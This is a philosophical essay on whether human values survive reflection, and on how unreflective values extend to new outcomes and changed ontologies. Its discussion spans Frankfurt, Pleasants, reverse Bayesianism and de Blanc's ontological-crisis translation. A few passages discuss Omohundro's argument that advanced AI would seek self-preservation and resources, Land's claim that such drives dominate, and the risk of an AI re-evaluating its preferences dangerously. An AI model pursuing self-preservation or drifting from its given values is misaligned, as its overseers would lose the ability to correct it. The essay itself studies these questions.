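In a post before her review, Taylor defined human values as the goals of certain mechanisms in the brain. She assumed that the brain has at least one mechanism that roughly maximises something, and that evolution strongly influenced what it maximises. Her main example was avoiding pain. She set aside what people say about their values because they often say what others expect to hear. On her account, children learn what they are supposed to say but also have an inborn sense of what to aim for.

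One reader doubted that much of this is inborn, since the same species produced both the Jains, who try not to harm any living thing, and the armies of Genghis Khan. This contrast is good evidence that upbringing affects how people treat others, but weaker evidence against an inborn aversion to pain, which both groups presumably shared. Taylor thought that upbringing affects drives less than it affects what people say, because drives are harder to fake. But a drive that is hard to fake can still be easy to change. For example, a man who nearly drowns may develop a real fear of water that lasts the rest of his life.

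The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt had a longer list of inborn concerns. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he argues that people can't help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others, and being free of chronic suffering and endless boredom. Bernard Williams had written that people have a reason to go on living because they have projects they care about. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of seriously depressed people, and that everyone else wants projects because they intend to go on living and would rather not be bored. We can see that a man defending himself against an attacker has a reason to do so without knowing what his projects are.

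If Frankfurt is right about most people, as he seems to be, their love of life does not rest on an argument, so they would not lose it by finding a flaw in one. A philosopher who is convinced that death does no harm to the dead will still jump out of the way of a bus. The drive to live is therefore a good example of a stable value that does not come from thinking. It does little to limit what people care about, though. A hunger striker still wants to eat and to live, but she has come to care about a cause and refuses food for its sake.

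It is also unclear whether a drive is a value. For Frankfurt, a desire gives someone a reason to act only if they accept it as their own. He imagines suddenly feeling a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire horrifies him, and he denies that it gives him even a weak reason to act on it. Caring about something requires wanting it and also wanting to go on wanting it. Someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind if the desire vanished.

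On this view, a person could regard some of the aims of Taylor's mechanisms as an affliction, even if those mechanisms stayed the same for the person's whole life. A drive the person accepts is a better candidate for a value, but accepting it may involve thinking about it. Frankfurt adds that people accept most of their desires without noticing, so they have probably never thought about many of the drives they accept. Some of what Taylor calls stable machinery may therefore count as value on this view.

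### Love and what people cannot do

Martin Luther is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Frankfurt used him as an example of *volitional necessity*, a limit on what people can bring themselves to do or care about. *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift* explains that Luther knew he was able, in one sense, to do what he said he could not. Neither logic nor physical force prevented him, but he cared about something so much that he could not bring himself to betray it. Frankfurt also wrote about a mother who may be tempted to abandon her child but finds that she can't.

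Frankfurt thinks love creates reasons and does not need any. Children seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them. The love doesn't usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable.

Frankfurt uses the same idea to answer Hume's famous remark that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He agrees that this preference involves no mistake in logic, but he thinks anyone who had it would have something wrong with their will. He would also worry about someone who carefully weighed the two options before deciding to spare the world. For most people, choosing to destroy it is *unthinkable*, which means that no reason could get them to do it, though they can easily imagine it. People may even judge that they ought to do something and find, when the moment comes, that they can't. This is a good description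 of Huck when he failed to report Jim.

Frankfurt's examples show that people can't stop loving something by deciding to, but thinking may still change what they love. Similarly, people can't decide to believe that it is raining, but they can change their minds by looking out of the window. A woman who learns that her oldest friend has been lying to her for years may find that her affection slowly disappears, although she never chose to end it. Frankfurt says that people can sometimes take steps that encourage or discourage love, and that sometimes nothing affects it. So some loves may survive any amount of thought, but he gives no way to tell in advance which ones.

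*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* argues that people can form cares of their own, guided by norms, without first discovering something they can't help caring about. This challenges Frankfurt's claim that without such limits, people's decisions would be arbitrary and their wills too empty for them to govern themselves. If the paper is right, a person might have no values of Luther's kind and still live by values that are fully their own.

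Where these limits exist, they clearly restrain action. Frankfurt claims that they also limit "what it is in fact possible for us to care about". He thinks, for example, that someone who loved death or disability for its own sake would be unintelligible to the rest of us. But this rules out very little, since he also says that the object of love "can be almost anything", including people, groups, traditions and ideals. The mother who can't abandon her child may still come to love Icelandic poetry, or a religion she now finds absurd. She would be unable to follow the religion only if it told her to leave the child.

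Another of Frankfurt's arguments may seem to limit more strictly what a thinker can come to care about. He holds that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference. To show that one thing is important, a person would therefore have to show that something else is, and so on without end. He concludes that people can only start from what they already care about. *The Reasons of Love*, a review of Frankfurt's book of the same name, reports his view that nobody can find a reason to care about anything unless they already care about something.

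This limits what people can come to care about *for a reason*, but not what they can come to love, since Frankfurt also thinks that love needs no reasons and can have any cause. A woman might move to the coast for her husband's job and, after a few winters, love the sea for its own sake, though nothing she cared about before gave her a reason to.

### Moral certainties

Gandhi might say that he is simply certain that killing is wrong, rather than that he loves not killing. In *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, Pleasants (2015) argues that this certainty differs from knowledge, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between the two in *On Certainty*. People can justify, challenge or doubt the things they know. But in ordinary life nobody tries to justify the belief that this is their hand. They take such things for granted when they justify or doubt anything else. Pleasants thinks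 people have the same kind of certainty that it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody, unless there are special circumstances.

As a test, Pleasants suggests imagining a man who announces, in the middle of a general conversation, that it's wrong to kill people. His listeners would wonder why he had said it. Some philosophers have tried to explain what makes killing wrong, for example by saying that it deprives the victim of a valuable future. Pleasants agrees that it does, but thinks this is absurdly inadequate as an explanation. He says audiences typically laugh when he reads them such explanations.

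That is weak evidence, because stating anything obvious sounds odd. It would be strange to announce at dinner that Paris is bigger than Dijon, even though it's an ordinary fact that anyone can check. Pleasants has a better argument in his title. If someone doubted that killing people was wrong, it would be hard to understand what they meant by "wrong".

The main objection is that these certainties vary between societies. Two of his critics, Stefan Rummens and Robert Brice, point to practices such as slavery, infanticide and genocide. Brice adds that people's ideas of who is innocent, who is a threat and who counts as a person depend on their form of life. He concludes that social learning is how people "arrive at" the conviction that killing is wrong.

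Pleasants replies that every society has this certainty and allows exceptions to it, though the exceptions often differ. He thinks ordinary Germans under the Nazis still believed that killing was wrong but learned to see whole groups of people as dangerous and as less than persons. He also mentions that Himmler and Eichmann reacted with visceral horror when they saw mass killings they believed were justified.

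This reply keeps the certainty but removes most of its content. If the exceptions can grow to include millions of people who threatened nobody, then the only fixed belief is that killing is wrong unless someone thinks there is a good enough reason for it. Pleasants says that people can be sure about the usual cases even if they are unsure about unusual ones. This is true of many concepts, but a family hiding in an attic is an ordinary case of innocence. Himmler's horror shows at most that the reaction was stable, and it did not protect his victims.

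*Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties* (Fairhurst, 2019) uses two cases of euthanasia to argue that people can meaningfully doubt whether killing an innocent person is wrong and whether death is bad. Pleasants could treat euthanasia as another justified exception. But people often decide that it is an exception by asking what makes killing wrong and noticing that a dying patient has no future they want to keep, which is the sort of explanation Pleasants considers absurd.

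*Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, a reply to Fairhurst, describes moral certainties as unreflective and expressed in how people act, not in statements. This would make them unthought and explain how they could survive an argument. A doctor might conclude that ending a patient's life is right and find that her hands still shake. Thinking has changed what she believes she should do, but the shaking might still stop her.

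The certainty that killing is wrong does restrain most people, who abhor the idea of killing anyone themselves. This restraint is weaker than Luther's because, according to Pleasants, it concerns what people should not do rather than what they cannot do. A murderer can still be certain that murder is wrong. The certainty also doesn't determine whom people may come to care about. Pleasants accepts Singer's expanding circle as an example of growth in moral knowledge. If he is right, people kept this certainty while thinking led them to apply it to strangers and slaves.

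### Standards for judging other values

A commenter on a collection of Land's essays gave a different reason to think that some values are stable. Some thoughts had changed some of the commenter's values, but the commenter generally approved of the changes by the standard of more abstract "meta-values", which changed less. The opponent of green shoes may be an example of this, if he had always wanted to act out of goodwill. The commenter also expected to be able to learn most new mathematics without changing any values.

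Another reader asked whether any meta-values had stayed the same between the australopithecines, ape-like relatives of early humans that lived millions of years ago, and people in the West today. The commenter did not see how anyone could know, and thought that people need some leisure before many of their values show. A better answer is that natural selection, not thinking, turned the descendants of australopithecines into modern humans over many generations, so even a complete change in meta-values would not show that thinking changes meta-values.

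The same reader also asked whether the commenter would let their 1999 self shape the values of their present self, or the other way round. The commenter thought either would be mostly wise, because both selves would be humble about it. This answer is more relevant, since one person did the thinking in between, but it is that person's opinion about themselves, and people are not always good judges of how much they have changed.

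Some meta-values may last only because they are vague. Suppose the nurse deciding between her brother and strangers has always wanted to give everyone what she owes them. She could keep this standard whichever argument she heard first, and use it to approve either conclusion. A meta-value protects a person's other values only if it would reject some changes, but the stricter it is, the more it contains that thinking could change. The altruist might have a standard of never becoming indifferent to other people, for example, but the novel that turns readers into egoists would remove that standard along with the rest of her altruism.

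Meta-values have also probably been thought about. Most people reach standards such as "don't hold a value that depends on a mistake" by thinking about cases in which they were mistaken. If thinking produced the standard, Taylor's fourth step does not apply to it. A small child, though, may never have reflected on the standard of fairness she uses when she complains that her brother got the bigger slice of cake.

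Taylor seems to have a meta-value, since she recommends that people trust the values they would have on reflection more than their current ones. Someone who claims only that their meta-values are stable can therefore agree with her about most things, including that every particular value is open to revision. They disagree with her only if they think their standards for revising those values can't be revised.

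### Do all thinkers end up with the same values?

Land thinks that very few values survive unlimited thinking. He starts from Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, because these things help with nearly every goal. Omohundro treated these drives as means to other goals, but Land claims that they are the only final values that matter, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent. He argues that an agent devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any agent that limits its self-improvement for the sake of something else.

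Even if every intelligent agent pursued these things, they might still matter only as means to other goals. Bostrom's agent that wants to count grains of sand would protect itself so that it could go on counting. For a long time it might behave just like an agent that valued survival for its own sake. But it would destroy itself if that were the only way to finish the count.

Taylor similarly compares two superintelligent agents, one with the values that humans would have on reflection and one that wants paperclips. She expects them to agree for perhaps a million years about what to do, such as capturing the Sun's energy and sending probes across the galaxy, and then to disagree about what to build. She calls this a dispute over "luxury consumerism", but for both agents, what they build at that stage is the purpose of all the earlier work.

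A reader who sympathised with Land offered some evidence that final values converge too. The desire for complexity and for further thought seems to grow with intelligence from a thermostat to a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human. But this list is very short, and a thermostat doesn't want anything. The animals are also related, and natural selection may have made the cleverer ones curious because curiosity was useful. The pattern doesn't show that a clever person who thinks for longer will come to care only about thinking.

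Gillis (2016) argues more carefully in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*. An *ontological crisis* occurs when someone's account of what exists changes so much that they no longer know how their old values apply. For example, a woman whose main aim is to please God may stop believing in God. Gillis notes that a few people fall apart or join a reassuring cult after such a change, but most get through it.

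Gillis suggests that they manage this because no single, fixed utility function governs a human mind. The woman thinks about her loss of faith many times, sometimes when she is hungry, sometimes just after seeing a friend, and sometimes while imagining what her sister would say. Only some of these perspectives help, and as she combines those over time, her values shift.

If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, then any mind capable of original science must be open to changes in its values. Such a mind could drift towards an *attractor*, a set of values that thinkers tend to approach and then keep. Gillis mentions one possible attractor, the aim of keeping as many options open as one can.

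Both parts of this argument are uncertain. Gillis describes one way people cope with these crises, but doesn't show that there are no others. There may also be no attractor, or several. The nurse's scale, for example, had one at each end.

If Gillis is right, Gandhi can't do a great deal of original thinking and be sure of keeping his present values. He might eventually reach values that further thinking would not change. But he would have reached them by revising his picture of the world many times, so Taylor could not say that they rested on an unthought representation.

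## How far do values that were never thought about reach?

The doctor whose hands shake seems to have a response to killing that her conclusion about euthanasia did not change. According to Taylor's fourth step, a value of this kind reaches no further than the representation it depends on, which was also formed without thinking. Taylor supports this step only by asking which arrangement of stars a rabbit would prefer, and that question has a partial answer.

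### What a rabbit would prefer

Let *F*(*w*) be the list of features that a mind, or a part of it, registers in a world *w*. An unthought value gives each list a score *s*, so the value of a world is:

V(*w*) = *s*(*F*(*w*))

Two worlds with the same list get the same score, however complicated the scoring rule is, because the rule uses only the list. Dietrich and List's first axiom put the same limit on the man choosing dinner, but thinking could add the animal's death to his list. With an unthought value, thinking changes neither the list nor the scoring rule, so worlds that scored the same before someone thought still score the same afterwards.

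Suppose a rabbit registers food, cover and predators, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and scores them like this:

score = 2 × food + 3 × cover − 5 × predators

Someone now offers to turn the stars into computers in one of four ways.

| Arrangement | Food | Cover | Predators | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-shaped computers, no habitat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring-shaped computers, no habitat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
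| Ring-shaped computers and a meadow | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Ring-shaped computers and a meadow with foxes | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The balls and the rings could differ in every detail of their design and in everything they compute, and still get the same score. Taylor probably had pairs like this in mind. But keeping a meadow raises the score to 9, so the rabbit's value does favour some ways of using the stars over others, though only coarsely. If every feature takes a whole number, the score can only be a whole number from −50 to 50, so all possible arrangements of the galaxy fall into at most 101 levels.

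A real rabbit probably has no single score. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's sense of good and bad comes from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation in different contexts, and that no single utility function could replace them. If so, a hungry and frightened rabbit may have no fixed rate for trading food against safety, and the −1 in the table means little. But the limit still holds, because if two worlds are alike in every feature that any of these mechanisms responds to, including the features that set the context, none of the mechanisms can respond to them differently.

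### Indifference or no preference at all

A galaxy with no habitat has no rabbits, so no rabbit there can notice a lack of food. Whoever writes 0 in its row of the table has chosen to extend the rabbit's score to worlds without rabbits, and could have left the row blank.

Two zeros mean that the arrangements are equally good by the rabbit's value. Adding one unit of food to either would raise its score to 2 and make it better. A blank means that the value does not rank them, as with the woman who had no preference between life as a nun and life as a sailor. Similarly, it seems more natural to say that a man's fear of heights has no bearing on income tax than to say that it ranks all tax systems as equally safe.

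The difference between being indifferent and having no view hardly matters for a person with other values, who can choose by those values either way. It matters for an agent with nothing else to go on. If the agent is indifferent between rings and balls, it values them equally, so it would be a mistake to give up even a blade of grass to get rings instead of balls. If it has no view on how they compare, it could come to prefer rings without reversing an earlier judgment. Taylor's idea of raw material for values fits having no view better than it fits indifference.

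### Decoys

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that ignored their own eggs and tried to sit on a much larger artificial one. Biologists call such exaggerated decoys *supernormal stimuli*. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass has small bumps like those on a female's back.

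No ancestor of these beetles ever encountered a beer bottle, but the males were still strongly drawn to bottles. So a value that was never thought about can apply to completely new things, as long as they have features it responds to. Taylor's fourth step allows this because it limits the distinctions a value can make, not the kinds of object it can apply to.

The beetle makes no mistake by its own standards. We call its behaviour a misfire because the response evolved by helping beetles to reproduce, and a bottle cannot reproduce. People can often notice this kind of mismatch by thinking. Suppose that Gandhi's horror of killing responds only to blood, screams and the sight of a body. He would feel it during a convincing murder on stage, but not while signing an order to close a distant hospital. To feel the same horror about the order, he would have to think about who would die because of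 it. If he avoids thinking in order to protect his horror of killing, he protects it only for killings he can see or hear.

### Outcomes nobody had thought of

When Columbus set out for India, he could weigh arriving there against losing ships or turning back, but he could not weigh discovering a new continent, because that had not occurred to him. The example comes from *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), which gives a theory of how a rational person's beliefs and preferences change when the person becomes aware of something new.

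Here, a *state* of the world is a list of what each available act would lead to. If a captain can sail west or south, and each voyage either reaches India or turns back, there are 2² = 4 states. If he realises that a voyage might also end at an unknown continent, there are 3² = 9. If he learns of a third route instead, there are 2³ = 8.

In ordinary Bayesian learning, a person rules out some possibilities and shares their probability among the rest in proportion to how likely each already was. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the captain does the reverse, taking probability from the old possibilities in the same proportion and giving it to the new ones. If he used to think reaching India was one and a half times as likely as turning back, he still does.

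Suppose he is deciding whether to sail west or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 4 to him. He gives the voyage a 60% chance of reaching India, which is worth 10, and a 40% chance of turning back, which is worth 0, so sailing is worth 6. He then realises that he might find an unknown continent, and gives this a 50% chance. The chance of reaching India falls to 30%, and the chance of turning back falls to 20%. If finding the continent is worth *u*, sailing is now worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × *u* = 3 + 0.5 × *u*.

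| Worth of finding the continent (*u*) | Worth of sailing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | Sail |
| 2 | 4 | Either |
| −10 | −2 | Stay at home |

Nothing in the theory determines *u*. One axiom requires the captain to keep his old ranking of gambles over prizes he already knew about. Another requires him to keep his old ranking of any two plans that have the same results in all the new states. Neither axiom compares the continent with India. Karni and Vierø accept that their theory does not predict the probabilities of new events either, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not predict the probabilities people start with. They would infer the new numbers from the captain's choices once he is aware of the continent. They also assume that he can rank every pair of options, so he can never lack a preference. The theory therefore assumes the captain has already settled what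 the continent is worth to him, and does not explain how he settled it.

Values people already hold can settle how good or bad a new outcome is if they cover the features that matter. Karni and Vierø also mention syphilis, which they describe as new to Europeans after the discovery of the New World. Nobody needed to reflect for long to dislike it, because it caused pain and sores, which people already disliked. The continent was harder to value because a desire for profit and a safe return left out much of what mattered about it, such as what would happen to the people who lived there.

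Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their approach to people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine, and assigned those things a utility too. The captain can then be hopeful or fearful about the unknown in general, as Gandhi may be about Land's pill. But the captain has no basis for preferring one unknown thing to another while he cannot describe any of them.

### Does a new possibility leave the old ones alone?

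Not everyone accepts that old probabilities should keep their proportions. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, a possibility he had not thought of.

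Suppose he had thought an affair four times as likely as an innocent friendship. The rule would require him to keep thinking so. But a party would explain the secrecy, and people who plan one together are probably just friends. It seems rational for him to become less suspicious.

Anna Mahtani published another counterexample in 2021. A guest in the flat Bob shares with his landlord hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Since Bob is the only tenant she knows of, she also thinks the singer is equally likely to be a tenant or the landlord. Then she realises that there might be a second tenant. If she gives the second tenant any chance of being the singer and keeps Bob and the landlord equally likely, a tenant becomes more likely than the landlord, so she cannot keep both of the old proportions.

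One response is to divide the change into two steps. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) accepts that becoming aware of something often provides information as well. The man could first add the party to the possibilities he considers, keeping the old proportions between his probabilities, and then update on what he learns from the suggestion. Steele and Stefánsson reject this kind of defence because nothing more has happened for him to learn from, so the second step has no clear cause. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of how people revise the set of possibilities before we can say how their beliefs should extend to it. Schipper (2025) shows that a person who is even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may abandon them on becoming aware of something new, and suggests that this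 may suit the transformative experiences Paul described.

These arguments are about beliefs, but Steele and Stefánsson's diagnosis may also apply to values, such as preferences among familiar outcomes. They think a new possibility changes how a person understands the old ones, so no clear line separates the attitudes that should stay fixed from those that may change. Before sound recording was invented, a woman might have preferred hearing a famous singer once to owning a new coat. When she learns that she could listen to the singer whenever she likes, the concert may seem less precious to her, or more precious because the singer will be in the room. A defender of the rule could say she never valued the concert as such, only a concert she could not hear again. But she had no reason to separate the two before she knew about recordings.

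The rabbit's score for grass stays the same whatever else it meets, because its scoring rule never compares grass with anything new. Karni and Vierø's requirement that people keep their old rankings is therefore most plausible for values that were never thought about, and least plausible for people who consider how a new possibility bears on what they already cared about.

### Do people have an answer ready?

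In a 1991 article, "Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether people who answer questions about their values are reporting values they already held. On one view, people have *articulated values*, which give them an answer to almost anything, so an interviewer only has to ask clearly. On the opposite view, people have a few *basic values* and must work out an answer to each unfamiliar question when asked. Fischhoff also described positions in between, on which people have stable views about some aspects of a question and infer the rest.

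He suggested that people are more likely to have a ready answer when they have experienced the consequences, have had time to think, and are familiar with the way the question is asked. A shopper usually knows whether she prefers apples to oranges. But if she is asked how much she would pay each year to save a rare fish she has never heard of, she may have no preference to report, and may base her answer on the wording of the question.

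A well-known survey from the early 1990s suggests how rough such answers can be. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. Those who read about 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those who read about 20,000 offered $78, and those who read about 200,000 offered $88. People would give roughly these answers if their value responded to the image of one helpless bird covered in oil and not to the number of birds.

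The respondents may also have named an amount that seemed a decent contribution to a good cause, so the survey doesn't show that they had no view about numbers. Most of them would presumably have agreed that losing 200,000 birds is worse than losing 2,000 if asked to compare the two.

Fischhoff's basic values are a lot like Taylor's raw material. If Fischhoff is right that people must infer most of their answers, even thoughtful people have no ready value for most questions that are new to them. Unlike the rabbit, they can think about such a question and arrive at a value.

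### When the features themselves disappear

Discovering a new continent doesn't change where India is. But people sometimes learn that nothing in the world quite corresponds to the features they cared about. Gillis's example of such an ontological crisis was a woman who stops believing in God. In 2012, Wei Dai doubted that this case is severe, because only gods disappear from her picture of the world, while she, other people and ordinary objects remain. One of his readers pointed out that the loss is enormous for someone who derives every duty from what God wants.

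Wei Dai gives the example of a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and people. When a prankster replaces this model with modern particle physics, the robot crashes, because its utility function needs a list of objects and the new model has none. *Ontological crisis*, an online reference entry, mentions that an advanced AI system might similarly lose its ability to understand the world, or re-evaluate its preferences in a dangerous way.

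De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed that such an agent should translate its old utility function. For each state *x* in the new ontology, the agent finds the states *y* in the old one that *x* most resembles, and gives each a probability φ(*y* given *x*). The new utility of *x* is the average of the old utilities:

U′(*x*) = Σ φ(*y* given *x*) × U(*y*)

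In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other place has a utility of 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

De Blanc looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model stand in for the other. Starting from a place in the new corridor, the agent should be able to translate it into the old one, predict there what a step to the right would do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. The two models should also agree about what the agent would see. De Blanc added up the differences between these predictions, and had a program adjust the translations little by little to make the total as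 small as possible. The program found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and he reported the best from ten runs:

| Place in the new corridor | Place in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If it had instead wanted to be as far right as possible, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the middle place would have had a utility of about 1.5, which also seems sensible.

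De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the calculations become impractical for large models. An agent that cared only about its own perceptions would not need the method, since a new theory of the world does not change what it perceives. But de Blanc wants agents to change the world, and perceptions are only signs of those changes. An agent that cared only about perceptions could be content with a decoy, like the beetle with its bottle.

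Translation has a limit like the rabbit's. If two new states translate into the same old states with the same probabilities, they get the same utility. Suppose an agent wants to get as far as possible along a road with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and learns that the road really has a hundred. If positions 40 to 49 all translate into the old position 4, the agent will be indifferent between 40 and 49, although 49 is further along. A designer could prevent this by requiring neighbouring positions to have slightly different utilities. That seems reasonable, but the old utility function doesn't include this requirement.

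### Is choosing a translation a matter of preference?

The corridor is an easy case partly because the agent can see when it has reached an end. But in the old corridor, the right end was also the place three steps from the left end, and the agent's goal did not distinguish between these descriptions. In the new corridor, they refer to different places. De Blanc notes that one could conceivably want the agent to stop three steps from the left end, one step short of the right end.

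Taylor thinks this kind of trouble is general. Ideally, a new ontology would only add detail to the old one, so that everything in the old one had an exact counterpart. Changes in physics have not been like that. She compares them to learning that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently. A person has to distort the old floor plan to line it up with the new one. They could choose the translation with the least distortion, but that requires a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks choosing a measure is more like having a preference than following a rule of rationality.

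Suppose two friends, one on Earth and one on a fast ship far away, want to drink a toast at the same moment. According to relativity, whether distant events happen at the same moment depends on how the observer is moving. The friends could drink at the same moment as judged from Earth, or as judged from the ship. Or they could settle for drinking at times when neither toast could have affected the other. If there were no limit on how fast an influence could travel, these options would all be the same. The friends' wish was only as exact as their understanding of physics, so it doesn't determine which option to choose, and any choice adds something to it.

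This is a good argument that old values do not always determine their own translation, but some translations are still better than others. A method that sent de Blanc's agent to the left end of the corridor would be worse by any measure that takes account of what the agent can see. Where all reasonable measures agree, as they seem to about the right end, it matters little which one people use. They need a further preference only where the measures disagree.

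Wei Dai hopes that a single general method might take an agent from any ontology to any other and solve many ethical problems at once. Taylor has looked at the problem for some time and is not convinced that it has a satisfactory solution. Wei Dai considers Taylor's doubt very weak evidence that no solution exists, which seems right, since few people have tried to find one. But he also takes seriously the possibility that no principled method exists, because evolution built the human picture of the world from many makeshift parts.

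People have mostly managed without a method. As Wei Dai describes it, they keep their everyday picture of the world and consult physics only when it helps them predict something. Someone who believes that apples consist of particles can go on liking apples without deciding which arrangements of particles count as one. Likewise, the rabbit's meadow is still there when a physicist describes it as a collection of atoms. So Taylor may go too far when she says that the unchanging part of human values is unlikely to apply to realistic physics, because it applies wherever something in the physicist's world is clearly enough a meadow, an apple or a person.

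Wei Dai doubts that this will keep working if people can one day copy their minds. In his everyday picture of the world, a selfish man treats exactly one thing as himself. If a machine made a perfect copy of him, two people would have equally good claims to be him. His wish to stay alive, which he never had to think about, would not settle whether only one of them needs to survive.

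## Can someone value things they cannot yet represent?

The man facing the copying machine has a wish that gives him no answer, but many other wishes seem to extend to things the person wishing cannot represent. People wanted water long before anyone could say what it consists of, and a woman who wants less suffering seems to want this even for animals she has never heard of. If people can value things they have no way to represent, Taylor's fourth step is false.

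A counterexample has to meet two conditions. The value must apply differently to situations that its owner, without thinking, represents as alike, and this difference must not result from thinking. If a value applies more widely only because its owner thought about it, the example supports Taylor, who believes that values come to apply to most of the world through thinking.

### Caring about new things as a means

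In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer. A woman who cared only about her family's health now had a reason to care which gas was in her hairspray, even if she had never heard of ozone.

If *f* stands for each list of features that her old value responds to, and *s* for the score it gives them, a new thing *z* is worth:

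V(*z*) = Σ P(*f* given *z*) × *s*(*f*)

Suppose a case of skin cancer in the family scores −100 and no cancer scores 0. A gas that raises the chance of cancer from 1% to 2% has an expected score of −2, while a harmless gas, which leaves the chance at 1%, has an expected score of −1, so she prefers the harmless one. Any other gas that leaves the chance at 1% also scores −1, even if it would turn every sunset green, because under this value gases differ only in how they affect her family's health.

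People can come to care about almost anything in this way, so the limit may not matter much in practice. But the woman's final concern has not grown. If someone invented a perfect sun cream, she would have no reason left to care about ozone. She also had to learn some chemistry, so she came to care about the ozone layer through thinking, even if chemists did most of it for her. Caring about means is therefore consistent with Taylor's limit.

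### Values with a general content

Someone who wants there to be less suffering doesn't seem to need a list of the creatures that can suffer. If octopuses suffer, her value covers them, even if she has never seen one and couldn't tell whether one was in pain.

To want less suffering, a person needs an idea of suffering as something that can be there without crying. Babies often cry when they hear another baby cry, but they are probably reacting to the sound and would not react to a baby in silent pain. Forming the idea takes some thought, though not necessarily thought about values. A four-year-old who has learned what "hurt" means may ask whether mowing the lawn hurts the grass. She has never considered whether suffering matters, or why. If she would mind the grass being in pain, she has an unreflective value that extends to things nobody taught her to care about.

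Taylor could reply that her fourth step concerns unthought *representations*, and that the girl's idea of hurt came partly from thinking. That defends the fourth step as worded but weakens her argument, which was meant to show that anyone who claims stable values must accept that their scope is narrow. The girl might keep her concern about suffering all her life, however much she reflects on it, and that concern would be both stable and wide in scope.

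General values can still have gaps, even one that looks as definite as "fewer people suffer". Euclid held that a whole is always greater than its part. People also judge that two groups are the same size if their members can pair off with nobody left over. These principles never conflict for finite groups, but they do for an endless row of people numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one world all of them have headaches, and in another only the even-numbered people do. The even-numbered people are only part of the row, so by Euclid's principle fewer people suffer in the second world. But person 1 in the first world can pair with person 2 in the second, person 2 with person 4, and so on, so by the pairing principle equally many people suffer in both.

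Most people would still choose the second world, because nobody there is worse off. It is harder to choose between a world where every second person has a headache and one where every third person does. Neither group contains the other, so Euclid's principle does not apply, and the pairing test makes the groups equal. A third method, comparing proportions, favors the world where one in three has a headache, but its result depends on the order in which people stand. A woman who has always wanted fewer people to suffer has never had to choose between these methods, so her value may not determine which one to use.

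### Wanting something one cannot describe

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that people can refer to things they can't describe accurately. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750 nobody could have told the two apart. Putnam thought an English speaker of the time who called the other liquid "water" would still have been wrong, because the word referred to the liquid in the rivers and lakes around English speakers. That liquid was H2O, although no one knew it yet.

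Desires may work in the same way. A mother wants her own baby to be well. If a nurse secretly swaps him for another baby on his first night, the mother may notice nothing and care for the other child just as tenderly. But if her own baby is not well, she hasn't got what she wanted. She would also refuse an open offer to exchange him for a baby who looked exactly the same. So she values two situations differently even though she can detect no difference in their features, and she did not need to reflect on her values to do so.

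This seems to refute the limit for some human values, but less clearly for the rabbit's. Shepherds can get a ewe that has lost her lamb to accept an orphan by dressing it in the dead lamb's skin. We could say that the ewe wants her own lamb and the shepherd has fooled her, or that she wants a lamb with a certain smell and now has one. Nothing she does seems to favour the first description. The mother is different because she understands that something could look exactly like her baby and not be him. Most children understand the difference between how a thing looks and what it is by about age five, well before they think much about what they value.

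### When nothing settles what someone wanted

The mother's wish is about her son because she gave birth to exactly one boy that night. Other wishes have no such definite object. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that people had been calling two different minerals "jade". Suppose a collector had loved jade for its own sake, whatever it might turn out to be. After learning of the discovery, she could go on loving both minerals, or only the one that made up most of her collection. Her earlier love of jade doesn't determine which, because the pieces she had admired were not all the same mineral.

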